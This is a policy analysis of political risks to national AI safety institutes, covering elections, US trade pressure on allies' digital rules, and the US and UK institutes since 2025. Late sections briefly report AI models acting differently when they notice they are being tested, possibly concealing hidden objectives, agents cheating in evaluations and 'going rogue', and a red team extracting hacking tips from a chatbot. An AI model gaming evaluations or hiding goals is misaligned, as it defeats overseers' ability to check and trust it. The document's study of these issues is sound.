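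The case for a Trump effect is weaker in Australia. Trump made no claim on its territory, and in April he set his general tariff on its goods at 10%, his lowest general rate. The opposition also made its own mistakes, including a plan to end working from home for public servants, which it dropped during the campaign. The result would be easy to explain without Trump, though he may have made a conservative leader with a similar style look riskier.

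Spain's election suggests that standing up to Trump doesn't reliably help incumbents. Prime Minister Pedro Sánchez had quarrelled with him over NATO spending, the war with Iran and American military aircraft using Spanish bases (IBTimes UK, *Spain Election Puts Feijóo on Course for Power*). But Sánchez lost in November 2026, and Trump celebrated. For a backlash against Trump to help an incumbent party, there probably needs to be a direct threat to the country, as in Canada, and perhaps also a new leader whom voters don't blame for their other complaints.

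A backlash that kept an ally's government in office could make r negative for that pair of countries, but this would help only if that government wanted to keep its institute.

### The record up to November 2026

The growth of the far right over ten years looks like a strong common trend. *Right-Wing Populism in the Decade Since Brexit* (Chavda, 2026) compares the far right's position in several countries with its position in 2016. France's National Rally has gone from two seats in the National Assembly to 123, the most of any party. Alternative for Germany has gone from no seats in the Bundestag to 150 of 630. In Britain, however, 32% of the public have a favourable view of Nigel Farage's Reform UK, the same share that viewed his previous party, the UK Independence Party, favourably in 2016.

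The trend has also had reversals. Viktor Orbán's Fidesz party lost Hungary's parliamentary election in April 2026. Geert Wilders's Party for Freedom lost nearly a third of its seats in the Netherlands, and the Sweden Democrats lost support for the first time in 16 years. In the same period, Alternative for Germany won a historic victory in a regional election in eastern Germany. Two countries' far-right vote shares could look highly correlated because both rose over ten years, even if their changes from one election to the next were unrelated. A single correlation therefore can't describe both the long trend and the short swings, which pose different risks.

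In November 2026 the American and Spanish votes went in opposite directions. On 3 November the Democrats won both houses of Congress. The Republicans had held the Senate by 53 seats to 47, according to Outlook India's *US Midterm Election Results 2026* (2026). The Indian Express' *US midterm election results 2026* (2026) reported the Democrats ahead by 54 to 44 the next day, with two races undecided. Prothom Alo's *Democrats take US Congress in sweeping midterm repudiation of Trump* attributes the result to high living costs, the unpopular war with Iran and anger at Trump's conduct in office. Trump remains president, so the executive agencies still answer to him.

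Spain voted on 29 November, and the conservative People's Party and the far-right Vox together won a majority. Turnout was 79.5%, the highest since 1982 (Devereux, Waldersee and Pinedo, 2026, *Spain’s conservatives win election, expected to rule with far right*). Most of the causes of the result were specific to Spain. Housing was the voters' main worry, but corruption scandals around Sánchez, two fatal train crashes and a national power cut had also damaged him.

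These two votes look like evidence of a negative correlation when scored on a left–right scale, but of a positive one when scored by whether the party in power lost. With so few elections, the choice of scale can determine whether the measured correlation is positive or negative.

Larger tests are coming, including France's presidential and parliamentary elections in the spring of 2027. The Irish Times describes Marine Le Pen of the National Rally as the clear front-runner for the presidency. Poland votes later that year, and nationalist parties that together have nearly half of the national vote could unseat Donald Tusk's liberal coalition. Italy must vote before the end of 2027, and Estonia, Finland, Greece and Slovakia also have parliamentary elections due.

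The Italian result may be the most informative about whether voters are turning to the right or against incumbents. In France and Poland, either shift would favour the same parties. In Italy the right already governs under Giorgia Meloni, so a general turn to the right should help her and a general revolt against incumbents should hurt her. One result will not be conclusive, especially since a newer party, National Future, is also competing for votes on her right.

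### Why staggered dates help

Voters can act on a passing mood only if there is an election while it lasts. Suppose a mood lasts 18 months and each country votes once every four years, on a date unrelated to the other countries' dates. The chance that a given country votes during the mood is 37.5%, and the chance that two given countries both do is 14%. In the other 86% of cases, voters in at most one of the two countries can change their government while the mood lasts.

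Kayser's results come from surveys that asked people in every country, at around the same time, how they intended to vote, so they measure how opinion moves. Governments should move together less closely than opinion in the short run, because most are between elections at any given moment.

Staggered election dates give much less protection against a trend that lasts for decades. Paloheimo (2014), in *Politiikan pitkät syklit ja poliittisen kentän uusjako*, describes how support for social democratic parties grew in most of Western Europe from the 1950s to the 1970s and has declined in most countries since the 1980s. Every country holds several elections during a trend that long, so staggering only delays the damage, although a two-year delay would give a government time to enlarge its own institute after an ally had lost one.

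Election dates are not especially well spread at present. Four of the EU's five largest members vote within about 13 months, and prime ministers can bring elections forward, as Sánchez did after parliament rejected his housing decrees. Britain need not hold a general election until August 2029, and the United States next elects a president in November 2028. On timing alone, a British institute complements capacity in the large EU countries better than a second institute in one of them would. However, staggered elections don't protect against governments changing their policies between elections.

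### Votes, office and blocking minorities

A small change in votes can produce a complete change of government or no change, and the Spanish figures show both. The 2023 figures come from Sur in English's *Feijoo wins election again as Vox surge reshapes path to Moncloa* (2026), and those for 2026 from IBTimes UK.

| | July 2023 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| People's Party, share of vote | 33.1% | 32.5% |
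| Vox, share of vote | 12.4% | 16.1% |
| Both parties, share of vote | 45.5% | 48.6% |
| Both parties, seats (majority: 176) | 170 | 184 |
| Outcome | Sánchez stayed in office | Right-wing government likely |

In 2023 the People's Party came first, but its leader, Alberto Núñez Feijóo, fell four votes short of a majority when he tried to become prime minister. Three years later his party had a slightly smaller share of the vote, but he was close to taking office because Vox had grown. Some reports give the People's Party 134 seats in 2026 instead of 132. Fernández-Pontes, Ionta and Simon Arboleas explain in *Spain* that the larger figure includes two seats that belong to a smaller allied party.

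The new parliament meets on 23 December, and Devereux and colleagues expect difficult negotiations over posts. Vox might join the government or support it from outside. These talks, and the choice of responsible minister, would affect an AI institute far more than a three-point change in vote share would.

Elsewhere, large vote shares have not led to office. The National Rally is the largest party in the French National Assembly and Alternative for Germany is the second largest in the Bundestag, but neither is in government. Using their vote shares to measure political risk would overstate the danger so far, but it would also understate how quickly the danger could arrive if other parties agreed to work with them, as some centre-right parties in Europe have begun to do.

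To pass most EU laws, the Council, where national ministers vote, needs the support of 55% of member states, representing at least 65% of the EU's population. Four or more states can block a law if together they have more than 35% of the population. The Irish Times describes a possible group of Eurosceptic-led states by the end of 2027, in which France, Spain and Poland join Czechia, Italy, Romania, Slovakia and Slovenia.

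The last five of these countries have about 21% of the EU's population. Adding France would bring them to nearly 37%, enough to block a law. Adding Spain or Poland alone would not be enough, but adding both would. So the French election could matter more for EU legislation than either of the others, even if the swings in votes were similar. Spain's place on the list is also doubtful, because Feijóo's party sits in the same European Parliament group as the party of the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen.

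A blocking minority of this kind could stop new AI rules but could not by itself repeal old ones, because repeal also needs a majority. Correlated elections therefore threaten existing EU law less than they threaten an institute that one minister can close.

### A range for r

For support among European voters, the evidence is compatible with a correlation of about 0.1 to 0.4. The low end comes from spreading Kayser's long-run effect over seven neighbours, and the high end from attributing nearly all of it to one.

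Failures should be less correlated than support, because an institute can survive a moderate fall in support. If an institute fails when support is in the lowest fifth of its distribution, and support in the two countries is jointly normal, a correlation of 0.1 in support becomes about 0.05 in failures, and 0.4 becomes about 0.23. The chance of losing both institutes would then be between 0.048 and 0.076, compared with 0.04 if they were independent and 0.1025 in the earlier common-shock example. On these numbers, correlated elections alone would leave most of the benefit of a second institute.

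This range is little more than an informed guess. It is based on eight European countries in a period that ended before the euro and before most of the far right's growth. It also assumes that every loss of support has the same effect on an institute in every country. The normal distribution has no tail dependence, so the range would be too low if the worst political years tended to coincide. There is no comparable estimate for the United States and its allies, and after the Canadian election even the sign of r is uncertain.

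Rough counts of who holds office suggest that over a generation European governments may move together much more than Kayser's figures imply. In late 1998 the centre left was in power, alone or in coalition, in 13 of the EU's 15 member states, according to The Irish Times. Before the Spanish election it had only three of the 27 heads of government. If those two dates were typical, r would be about 0.57. But 1998 was an unusually good year for the centre left, and the second count, unlike the first, leaves out centre-left parties that are junior partners in a coalition.

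Voting data also leave out the pressure that governments put on one another between elections. A powerful ally could persuade several governments to weaken their institutes without changing the result of any election, and r would then be higher than an estimate based on voting data.

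## How US policy reaches allied governments

The United States has pressed its allies hard over digital policy since January 2025, mainly over taxes on technology companies and rules for online platforms. The effect of this pressure on AI safety rules is much harder to establish.

### Tariffs

President Trump set out the policy in a memorandum of 21 February 2025, *Defending American Companies and Innovators From Overseas Extortion* (White House, 2025). In it he promises tariffs against foreign taxes, fines and regulations that discriminate against American companies or burden them disproportionately. He singles out digital services taxes, which fall on the revenue of large online companies, and names those of France, Austria, Italy, Spain, Turkey, the United Kingdom and Canada.

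The memorandum does not mention AI, but parts of it could apply to AI rules. It covers regulations that "could inhibit the growth or intended operation" of American companies, which an official could take to include a law that delays a model's release. It also covers practices that could make a company "jeopardize its intellectual property", which might include a demand for access to an unreleased model.

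The usual instrument is Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, which lets the US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, investigate a foreign practice and respond with tariffs. It has mattered more since February 2026, when the Supreme Court struck down the tariffs that Trump had imposed under emergency powers. Replacing them through Section 301 is slow. According to The National Law Review's *Tariff-ied!* (2026), Greer's office opened a set of cases about excess manufacturing capacity on 11 March, published its findings on 25 November and will begin hearings on 25 January 2027.

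Threats come much faster. In August 2025 Trump threatened countries that tax or regulate American technology firms with tariffs and limits on chip exports (Butler 2025, *Trump threatens tariffs on nations imposing digital taxes on US tech*). In June 2026 he threatened a 100% tariff on EU countries planning new digital taxes (Law360, *Trump Threatens 100% Tariff For EU Nations Planning DSTs*). In July the EU fined Google €890 million under its Digital Markets Act, which limits how the largest platforms can use their market power. The next day Trump promised to open a Section 301 case "immediately" (Hallam 2026, *Trump threatens EU with tariff probe over Google, tech fines*). Four months later a conservative column in Townhall, *Despite Midterm Sweep, Trump Can Fulfill His Day One Promise to Americans* (2026), was still urging him to start it formally.

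US threats have come to little before. Trump's first administration investigated several digital taxes under Section 301 and then struck a deal that avoided tariffs, according to Skadden's *Trump Revives and Expands the Battle Over Digital Services Taxes* (2025). Threats can still affect timing. In September 2025, The Hill reported that the EU had delayed a fine on Google while waiting for Washington to cut tariffs on cars. The EU imposed the fine within days anyway.

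### Security, chips and visas

Most allies rely on the United States for part of their defence, and all rely on American chips. In September 2024, JD Vance, then a candidate for vice president, suggested that American support for NATO could depend on how Europe treated Elon Musk's platform X. There is little evidence that Washington has since tied military protection to AI rules, but the link need not be explicit. Kraus notes that the administration twice paused military support for Ukraine and discussed annexing Canada and Greenland. He argues that leaders who want to calm relations may hesitate to promote AI policies that Washington dislikes. This caution would be hard to detect, because the public rarely hears about proposals that ministers quietly drop.

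Chips and AI supply chains give Washington a more specific way to influence allied governments. *Pax Silica* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a draft State Department letter from August 2026 warning 35 partner countries that they could not also join China's AI framework. The title refers to a non-binding American arrangement for securing supplies of minerals, semiconductors and AI models. The draft concerned loyalty in the contest with China, not safety testing, but if Washington enforced it, a government that wanted to share safety work with both blocs would have to choose between them.

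On 23 December 2025 the State Department imposed visa bans on five Europeans, accusing them of pressing American platforms to censor speech. One was Thierry Breton, a former EU commissioner who had championed the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on illegal and harmful online content. The other four worked for nonprofits that campaign against online hate and disinformation. European leaders condemned the bans, and the EU kept the law.

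The dispute was about speech on platforms, but a similar ban on foreign AI evaluators could seriously disrupt their work, because they need to work closely with frontier developers, most of which are in California.

### Companies, investment and example

Trump's memorandum told the Trade Representative to set up a process for American companies to report foreign rules. The Google fine shows how company and government pressure can combine. Two days before the fine, 25 members of Congress asked Trump for trade investigations into EU technology rules (Foo, *US lawmakers urge Trump to act against EU tech rules*, 2026). On the day of the fine, Greer said real dialogue could happen only "during a ceasefire" (USTR, *Ambassador Greer Issues Statement on the European Union Creating Uncertainty*, 2026). After Trump's threat, a Google spokesman welcomed the intervention, according to The News International's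 *Trump orders EU trade probe over $1B Google fine* (2026).

Think tanks supply some of the arguments. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), in Washington, has argued for using Section 301 against the Digital Markets Act and has published a critique of South Korea's competition authority. In that critique, *South Korea’s Antitrust Regime Burdens American Innovators*, Nicastro, Balbontin and Kim (2026) calculate that the average penalty on an American firm from 2016 to 2025 was 21 times the average on a Korean one. The ratio falls to three without cases about abuse of a dominant position. These averages don't show how much of the gap is due to bias, because the American firms involved may be much larger.

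Kraus reports that the Trump administration lobbied against implementing the EU's AI Act. European companies did so too. Cédric O, a former French minister who co-founded Mistral, warned in 2023 that the costs of complying with the act could kill the company.

Governments also compete for investment, which gives them a reason to offer light rules even if nobody demands them. In November 2026, Trump said he would not let American companies build data centres abroad and threatened them with heavy taxes if they did. ČT24's *Trump chce udržet datová centra v USA, firmám hrozí obřími daněmi* adds that he had not yet told his staff about the plan, and that Congress holds the power to levy federal taxes. If he carried out the plan, allies would have less to gain by relaxing their rules for American investors, but they would also have less computing power nearby.

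The American example may matter more than any threat. Its best-known statement is Vance's speech at the Paris AI summit on 11 February 2025, in which he dismissed "hand-wringing about safety" and said that restrictions would paralyse one of the most promising technologies in generations. He also attacked the EU's laws on data protection and online content and asked for international rules that would foster AI. Unlike a tariff, the speech gave other leaders an argument they could adopt.

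Several allied decisions came soon enough after Vance's speech to look like imitation, but the speech cannot have caused all of them. Britain renamed its AI safety institute three days later. The European Commission announced the withdrawal of its AI liability directive the same week, but did so in a work programme that it adopted on the day of the speech and must have prepared earlier. France had questioned the directive well before Trump's election, though his return to office may still have influenced the Commission's decision.

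### Canada and South Korea

Canada's withdrawal of its digital services tax is the clearest case of an ally giving way. Trump broke off trade talks over the tax on 27 June 2025, three days before the first payments were due. On 29 June the Canadian government announced that it would rescind the tax so that the talks could resume. Canadian businesses had complained about the tax for years, but only American pressure explains why the government dropped it that weekend.

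Canada gained little from the concession. A month later Trump raised the tariff on many Canadian goods from 25% to 35%, and in October he broke off the talks again, this time over a television advertisement.

The case concerns only a tax. Canada's proposed AI law died on 6 January 2025, when Justin Trudeau suspended Parliament. Trump took office two weeks later, so his administration did not cause the bill's failure.

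In a joint statement in November 2025, South Korea promised that American companies would face no discrimination or unnecessary barriers in its laws on digital services, including network fees and platform regulation. SBS, a South Korean broadcaster, reported in *트럼프 행정부, 한국·EU·호주 디지털 규제 무역법 301조 조사 검토* that American negotiators had repeatedly warned of a Section 301 case during the talks. American pressure very probably explains the promise. It is less clear how much it explains the slow progress of South Korea's platform bills, because Korean internet companies also opposed them.

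The dispute continued despite the promise. In July 2026 South Korea's trade minister, Yeo Han-koo, spent four days in Washington meeting Greer, ten members of Congress and companies including Google and Apple. 박 (2026) reports in *美 301조 후속조치 앞두고…여한구, 워싱턴서 '통상 외교전'* that he told the companies Korean digital rules did not single out any country. In November Greer's office was nevertheless preparing a case against those rules.

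South Korea's AI law, by contrast, passed the National Assembly in December 2024 and took effect in January 2026, two months after the joint statement. The phrase "digital services" is broad enough to cover AI, but the American complaints that SBS describes concern platforms and the treatment of the online retailer Coupang.

### The EU and Britain

The EU delayed the AI Act's duties for high-risk uses, such as hiring, until December 2027 and August 2028, but the delay does not cover the testing of frontier models. Washington had pushed for looser rules. Besides the lobbying that Kraus describes, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick pressed European officials to reconsider their digital regulations, according to ITIF (2026). In August 2025, the Commission insisted that its digital laws "were not on the table" in trade talks, naming the Digital Markets Act and the Digital Services Act but not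 the AI Act.

The delay also had strong European causes. Mario Draghi, a former head of the European Central Bank, delivered a report on competitiveness to the Commission in September 2024, two months before Trump's election. He argued that heavy and overlapping regulation, including the AI Act, held back European technology companies. A year later he called for a pause in the high-risk rules. Large European companies had also asked for a pause, and the technical standards that firms needed to comply were late.

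The United States pushed hardest against the Digital Markets Act and the Digital Services Act, but the EU kept issuing fines under both. The EU gave way on the AI Act, which its own businesses wanted changed. If American threats had been the main cause, the EU would probably have given way on the first two laws instead. The threats may still have made the delay to the AI Act easier to pass. Draghi also measured Europe's performance against America's, so the United States influenced the debate through its economic success as well as its demands.

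Britain's postponed AI bill matters most for AI safety capacity. In July 2024 the new Labour government promised legislation for developers of the most powerful models, and ministers later said it would make the voluntary testing agreements legally binding. No bill has followed, and the government's AI update of 7 September 2026 did not list one. The Guardian reported in February 2025, citing Labour sources, that ministers were delaying the bill to align with the Trump administration. The report is the most direct evidence that the United States affected an ally's AI safety rules, but it relies on anonymous sources.

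Domestic politics also explains some of the British delay. The government published a plan for AI-led growth a week before Trump took office, and a bitter dispute over copyright made any AI bill harder to pass. Britain also did not give in to every American demand. It considered cutting its 2% digital services tax during trade negotiations but reached a deal without cutting it.

Canada's tax, Britain's bill and the EU's high-risk duties had not yet taken effect, while the British tax and the EU's two platform laws were already in force and survived. Dropping a plan is easier than closing something that already has staff, revenue or users. South Korea's AI law is an exception, because it was not yet in force when Trump took office but went ahead anyway. If the pattern holds more widely, established institutes are fairly safe from American pressure, while institutes and laws that governments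 have only promised are much more exposed.

### Resistance

American pressure has also made some Europeans more determined to regulate. The day after Trump's threat of August 2025, a Commission spokeswoman defended the EU's "sovereign right" to regulate (Bloomberg Government's *EU Defends Digital Taxes After Trump Calls Them Unfair on US* (2025)). In April 2026 the Commission was discussing the Digital Markets Act with American officials, "really for the first time ever", according to Greer (quoted in ITIF's *The Case for Using Section 301 to Retaliate Against Discriminatory EU Policies* (2026)). The Commission issued the Google fine three months later.

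In November 2026 António Costa, who chairs the meetings of EU leaders, revived the idea of an EU-wide digital tax. The US State Department objected. France, Italy and Spain, whose national taxes Trump's memorandum had targeted, support the idea, according to TechCentral.ie's *White House opposes proposed European tax on Big Tech*. One European diplomat dismissed worries about the American reaction, saying that Washington does not consider European feelings when it acts for itself (InfoCom's *Οι ΗΠΑ αντιτίθενται στον ψηφιακό φόρο που συζητά η ΕΕ* (2026)). But the tax needs the agreement of every member state, and Ireland firmly opposes it.

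Allied governments are unlikely to put up the same resistance on behalf of AI safety. A digital tax would help fund an EU budget of about €2 trillion, whereas AI testing costs money, so finance ministers have less reason to fight for testing. A desire for independence from American technology can even weaken AI rules, as it did when France sided with Mistral in 2023.

Franklin (2026) is more hopeful, arguing that the rift with Washington could let "middle powers" such as Britain and the EU cooperate on AI safety and talk more credibly to China. He proposes that they set mandatory safety rules for every model that operates in their territory, so that developers who want access to those markets have to comply. Franklin admits that the argument depends on "a heavy dose of hope". He also notes that the United States declined to endorse the 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report, which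 was published anyway.

### After Washington's change of course

In the autumn of 2026 the Trump administration began to treat advanced AI as a danger in its own right. On 25 September it announced a dialogue with China about that danger, according to Axios. Four days later the president and six technology companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls and outside auditors, according to the Associated Press. American officials had argued against foreign AI rules by saying that outside checks stifle innovation and that caution lets China take the lead. The dialogue and the accord weaken both arguments. But the administration could also cite the voluntary accord to allies as a reason not to pass binding laws.

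US trade demands did not soften. In late November the State Department was fighting the EU tax, and Greer's office was preparing cases against EU, South Korean and Australian digital rules. The office also proposed new tariffs on 14 economies, with higher rates for most of them if talks go poorly or partners fail to keep their commitments. So far the change of course has affected American companies and relations with China far more than it has affected US demands on allies. The Democrats' victory in the midterm elections may not reduce the pressure, because the president can bring Section 301 cases without Congress.

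### Common shocks and exposure

Tariffs have the widest reach of these channels. In July 2026 the United States imposed duties of at least 10% on about 60 trading partners, according to Transport Topics' *Trump threatens EU tariffs after Google fine*. Pressure that starts and stops for every ally at once, as it might with a change of president, raises the correlation between institutes' failures, r. Constant pressure, however widespread, would raise each institute's chance of failing, p, but not r.

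The response to the 2025 memorandum gives a very rough idea of the effect's size. Of the six taxes the memorandum named in the EU, Britain and Canada, only Canada's disappeared that year. Suppose there is an even chance that Washington presses its allies in a given decade, and that this pressure raises each institute's chance of failing by the same one in six, from 0.075 to about 0.24. Then r would be only about 0.05. If the pressure raised the chance to 0.5, r would be about 0.22. Institutes might be easier to give up than taxes because they bring in no revenue, but they also cost American companies less, so Washington has less reason to attack them.

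Imitation of US policy and competition for investment are probably more serious risks for AI safety than visa bans or complaints by single companies. They affect many governments at once, and a minister who sincerely believes that light rules bring growth will not resist them. Visa bans and company complaints are narrower, and a government can often contain the damage.

Tariff exposure also varies between allies. The proposed rates below, from November 2026, come from The National Law Review, and the last column is based on SBS.

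| | Proposed tariff for excess capacity | Higher rate if talks or commitments fall short | US case against digital rules in preparation |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | up to 15% | 20% | yes |
| South Korea | up to 15% | 25% | yes |
| Japan | up to 15% | 20% | not reported |
| Australia | none | none | yes |
| United Kingdom | none | none | not reported |
| Canada | none | none | not reported |

Canada's position is much weaker than the table suggests, because it sends roughly three-quarters of its exports to the United States. Britain is the least exposed to tariffs of the countries with a large institute, but it relies heavily on American intelligence and defence, and its testers need American developers to cooperate. The EU attracts the most threats but has a large market of its own, and no single minister can repeal its laws. A British institute and EU legislation are vulnerable to different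 kinds of American pressure, so they back each other up better than two institutes that depend on the United States in the same way.

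## The US and UK institutes since 2025

The American and British institutes date from the same week of November 2023, so they are the best pair for testing whether AI safety bodies lose capacity together. They had worked closely, and NIST lists a joint test of an unreleased model among their early projects. In 2025 both governments refused to sign an international declaration, and each renamed its institute and revised its purpose, but the two institutes diverged in 2026.

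### The refusal in Paris

The Paris AI summit ended on 11 February 2025 with a declaration in favour of open, inclusive and sustainable AI. About 60 countries signed it, including China, France and India, but Britain and the United States did not. Kraus treats the two refusals as part of a single retreat from safety.

But the two governments' stated reasons were quite different. In his speech at the summit, Vance objected to rules that hold companies back, while British officials complained that the text was too vague about global governance and paid too little attention to national security. Britain may also have wanted to avoid standing apart from Washington three weeks after Trump's inauguration, though ministers were unlikely to admit this.

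Anyone who scored only the signatures would record a perfect match between the two countries. Yet neither refusal cost either institute a single tester.

### The new mandates

Peter Kyle, the technology secretary in Britain's Labour government, renamed the British institute three days later at the Munich Security Conference. In the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, ministers said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. They gave it a criminal misuse team to work with the Home Office on problems such as AI-generated images of child sexual abuse, and promised it would work more closely with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory.

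Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick changed the US institute on 3 June 2025. In 2023 his department had asked it to develop standards for testing models and authenticating AI-generated content, and to help researchers deal with known harms. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) lists six new tasks, which do not include content authentication.

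| | UK AISI, February 2025 | US centre, June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Dropped | Bias | Authentication of AI-generated content; harms already known |
| Kept | Cyber, chemical and biological risks; risks from the models themselves | Voluntary testing agreements; cyber, chemical and biological risks |
| Added | Criminal misuse; closer work with defence | Assessments of adversaries' AI; opposition to foreign regulation |

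The two governments differed most over loss of human control. Kyle (2025) wrote to the chair of the Commons science committee that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people misusing them, and that Britain should not ignore this. He also told the institute to take a leading role in testing models from any country, open or closed. Under the American mandate, evaluations focus on "demonstrable risks" such as cyber, biological and chemical dangers. An official could use that phrase to rule out work on loss of control, because in mid-2025 it was hard to demonstrate outside experiments.

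We can learn almost nothing about the American centre's work from its second renaming, in 2026. In September Trump ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in place of "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI", according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* (2026). The centre became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* repeats the six tasks of 2025 nearly word for word with the new initials.

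An estimate of the correlation r based on who wins elections would miss shifts like the British renaming. Britain moved to the left in July 2024 and the United States to the right that November, but within a year both governments had taken "safety" out of their institute's name. In Britain, a Labour government renamed a body that the Conservatives had founded, without a populist first winning power. In *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, Kyle rejected "the doomsayers and the pessimists", a phrase that would have fitted easily into Vance's speech.

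### Narrower work or a safer name?

Many critics thought the new names marked a narrower purpose. Carvao (2025), in *Renaming US AI Safety Institute about priorities not semantics*, describes a turn from long-term risk and public accountability towards innovation and speed. TechRadar's *UK renames AI Security Institute, drops "safety" in pivot to cybersecurity* points out that "safety" is the wider term, since it also covers misinformation and effects on society. The AI Now Institute, in *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition* (2025), worries that the government was turning towards using frontier AI in defence, where the models' own weaknesses could endanger national security.

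Others thought that ministers had renamed the same work to suit the political mood. Kyle told Parliament that the new name reflected priorities the team had "always focused on", and the institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, agreed. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, reports a similar view of the American change from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, which said the core mission had survived because of support from both parties. People who wanted the institutes to survive had reason to say this whether or not it was true, so the institutes' later work is better evidence.

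UK AISI's work since the renaming mostly supports the second view, because the testing it has done would also have fitted its 2023 mandate. The Indian Express reported in May 2026 that the institute had found major safety gaps in every leading model it tested. Its red team needed about six hours to get hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest chatbot. It was the only government body outside the United States with access to Anthropic's Mythos model for safety testing, and it released its findings six days after Anthropic announced the model.

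Two other projects are stronger evidence that the institute's work extends beyond security. In 2025 it published a study finding that chatbots can change people's political opinions, a kind of social harm that TechRadar's definition of security excludes. It also studies whether models notice that they are being tested and change their behaviour, a question closely related to loss of control. *AI Security Institute* (Lloyd, 2025) still listed autonomous systems among the institute's main concerns in October 2025. The institute now describes its mission as giving governments a scientific understanding of "the risks posed by advanced AI", without limiting those risks to security.

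Bias is the topic that the UK institute has clearly dropped. Kyle assured the committee that his department would deal with it through other programmes, such as the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports ways to reduce discrimination by AI systems. A new prime minister abolished that department in July 2026 and divided its work among several others.

In *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) accept that UK AISI and other outside testers have expanded their work with frontier developers. But they argue that behavioural tests cannot show that a model has no hidden objective, because a model that conceals one during the test produces the same results as a model without one. In their view, governments narrowed the institutes' remits just as this problem became more pressing. UK AISI's research on models that recognise tests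 weakens this criticism by addressing part of the problem, but does not fully answer it, because the institute's researchers do not learn how companies build and train their models.

The American evidence is more mixed. Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025) predicted that the centre would pay more attention to AI's commercial potential while still evaluating safety, and testing did continue for about a year. In late November 2026 the centre's web page still featured an article on how AI agents cheat in evaluations, which is a safety topic. The news item beside it was an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released in June, and fits the tasks that Lutnick added. Any protection the new name gave the centre in 2025 ended a year later, when officials told it to stop publishing assessments.

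### The US centre loses its leaders and its voice

The centre's leadership became unstable in April 2026, when its new director lost the job within days, according to ABC News. At about the same time, Lutnick invited two White House officials to help manage the centre, CNA reports. They were Michael Kratsios, who runs the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. The next director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after about three months, while Washington was rethinking its oversight of frontier models (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*). The head of NIST has since also served as the centre's acting director.

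The order to stop publishing came in June, while Fall was still in charge, and members of Congress began asking about it in August. By then OpenAI had urged policymakers to give the centre more money and support. OpenAI would be unlikely to ask for this if it found the testing a serious burden, so pressure from the largest developers is probably not the main reason the centre stopped publishing.

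Reports differ on the details of the White House's role. In October CNA described a plan to move three senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. In November ABC News described an informal request that the centre's officials report to a White House office. A new Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton also coordinates federal AI policy and answers directly to Trump and his chief of staff, according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. With so many officials involved, outsiders can't easily tell who decides what the centre tests and who sees the results.

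The centre is still open. CNA notes that it has a part in the administration's framework for testing frontier models before release, so the government's private knowledge of these models may even be growing. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, told the Associated Press that the administration was treating model safety as a national security matter that needs secrecy, at the expense of consumer protection, privacy and civil rights. If he is right, the secrecy mainly harms the American public and foreign governments that used the centre's findings.

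### Britain moves its institute and adds money

Andy Burnham replaced Keir Starmer as British prime minister on 20 July 2026, the same day that Fall's resignation became public. The Straits Times' *Burnham picks Narayan as first British AI minister to attend Cabinet* reports that Burnham dissolved the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which had housed UK AISI. Under the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026), the institute moved to the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the prime minister.

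Both institutes moved closer to the head of government within a few months. Britain announced its institute's transfer in a public document and the institute kept publishing, while the American public learned of the US arrangements mostly from anonymous officials.

The British move still carried risks. Hogarth warned that civil servants leave when governments reorganise them at random, according to Raconteur's *Does Burnham’s AI gamble risk UK tech ambition?*, and the former government adviser Matt Clifford called the change "a big mistake". The institute had only an interim director in May. In September its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, gave up her full-time post for personal reasons and became vice-chair, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). The two institutes therefore differ less clearly in leadership turnover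 than in money and publication.

The additional £120 million came in the Budget of 28 October. Chancellor John Healey also set aside £40 million for a unit to investigate incidents in which AI agents go rogue, according to Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026). Ministers argue in HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) that the country will get the economic benefits of AI only if it can withstand cyber and biological threats. Kyle had justified the new name in 2025 with much the same argument, which evidently remained persuasive under a different prime minister and chancellor.

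Ministers might have paid for more testing in that Budget whatever the institute was called. The technology industry had lobbied for the money, according to *Budget Bytes* (2026) by the trade association techUK. Six days before the Budget, governments and companies around the world had also shut down websites after AI models found critical flaws in PHP, a widely used programming language, The Straits Times reported.

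American officials faced many of the same incidents, several involving American companies' models, but the centre's allocation was still $10 million in November. Shared shocks do not always push two countries' institutes in the same direction.

### What the budget figures mean

Published funding totals for UK AISI are hard to reconcile. The government announced £100 million for the original Taskforce in 2023 and the additional £120 million in 2026. The Indian Express puts government backing at £360 million as of May 2026, while Mint reports about £66 million a year.

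The £360 million total probably includes money promised for later years, because spending it all in the three years after the Taskforce began would have meant about £120 million a year, nearly twice Mint's figure. The total may come from adding the original £100 million to four years at £66 million, which makes £364 million. The Budget money would bring the cumulative commitment to about £480 million.

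Neither The Straits Times nor techUK gives the period that the Budget's £120 million covers, so the yearly increase is unclear. The money would raise an annual institute budget of £66 million by about 60% if spread evenly over three years, or nearly triple it if spent in one. At the exchange rate The Indian Express uses, £120 million is about $160 million, or 16 times the US centre's annual allocation.

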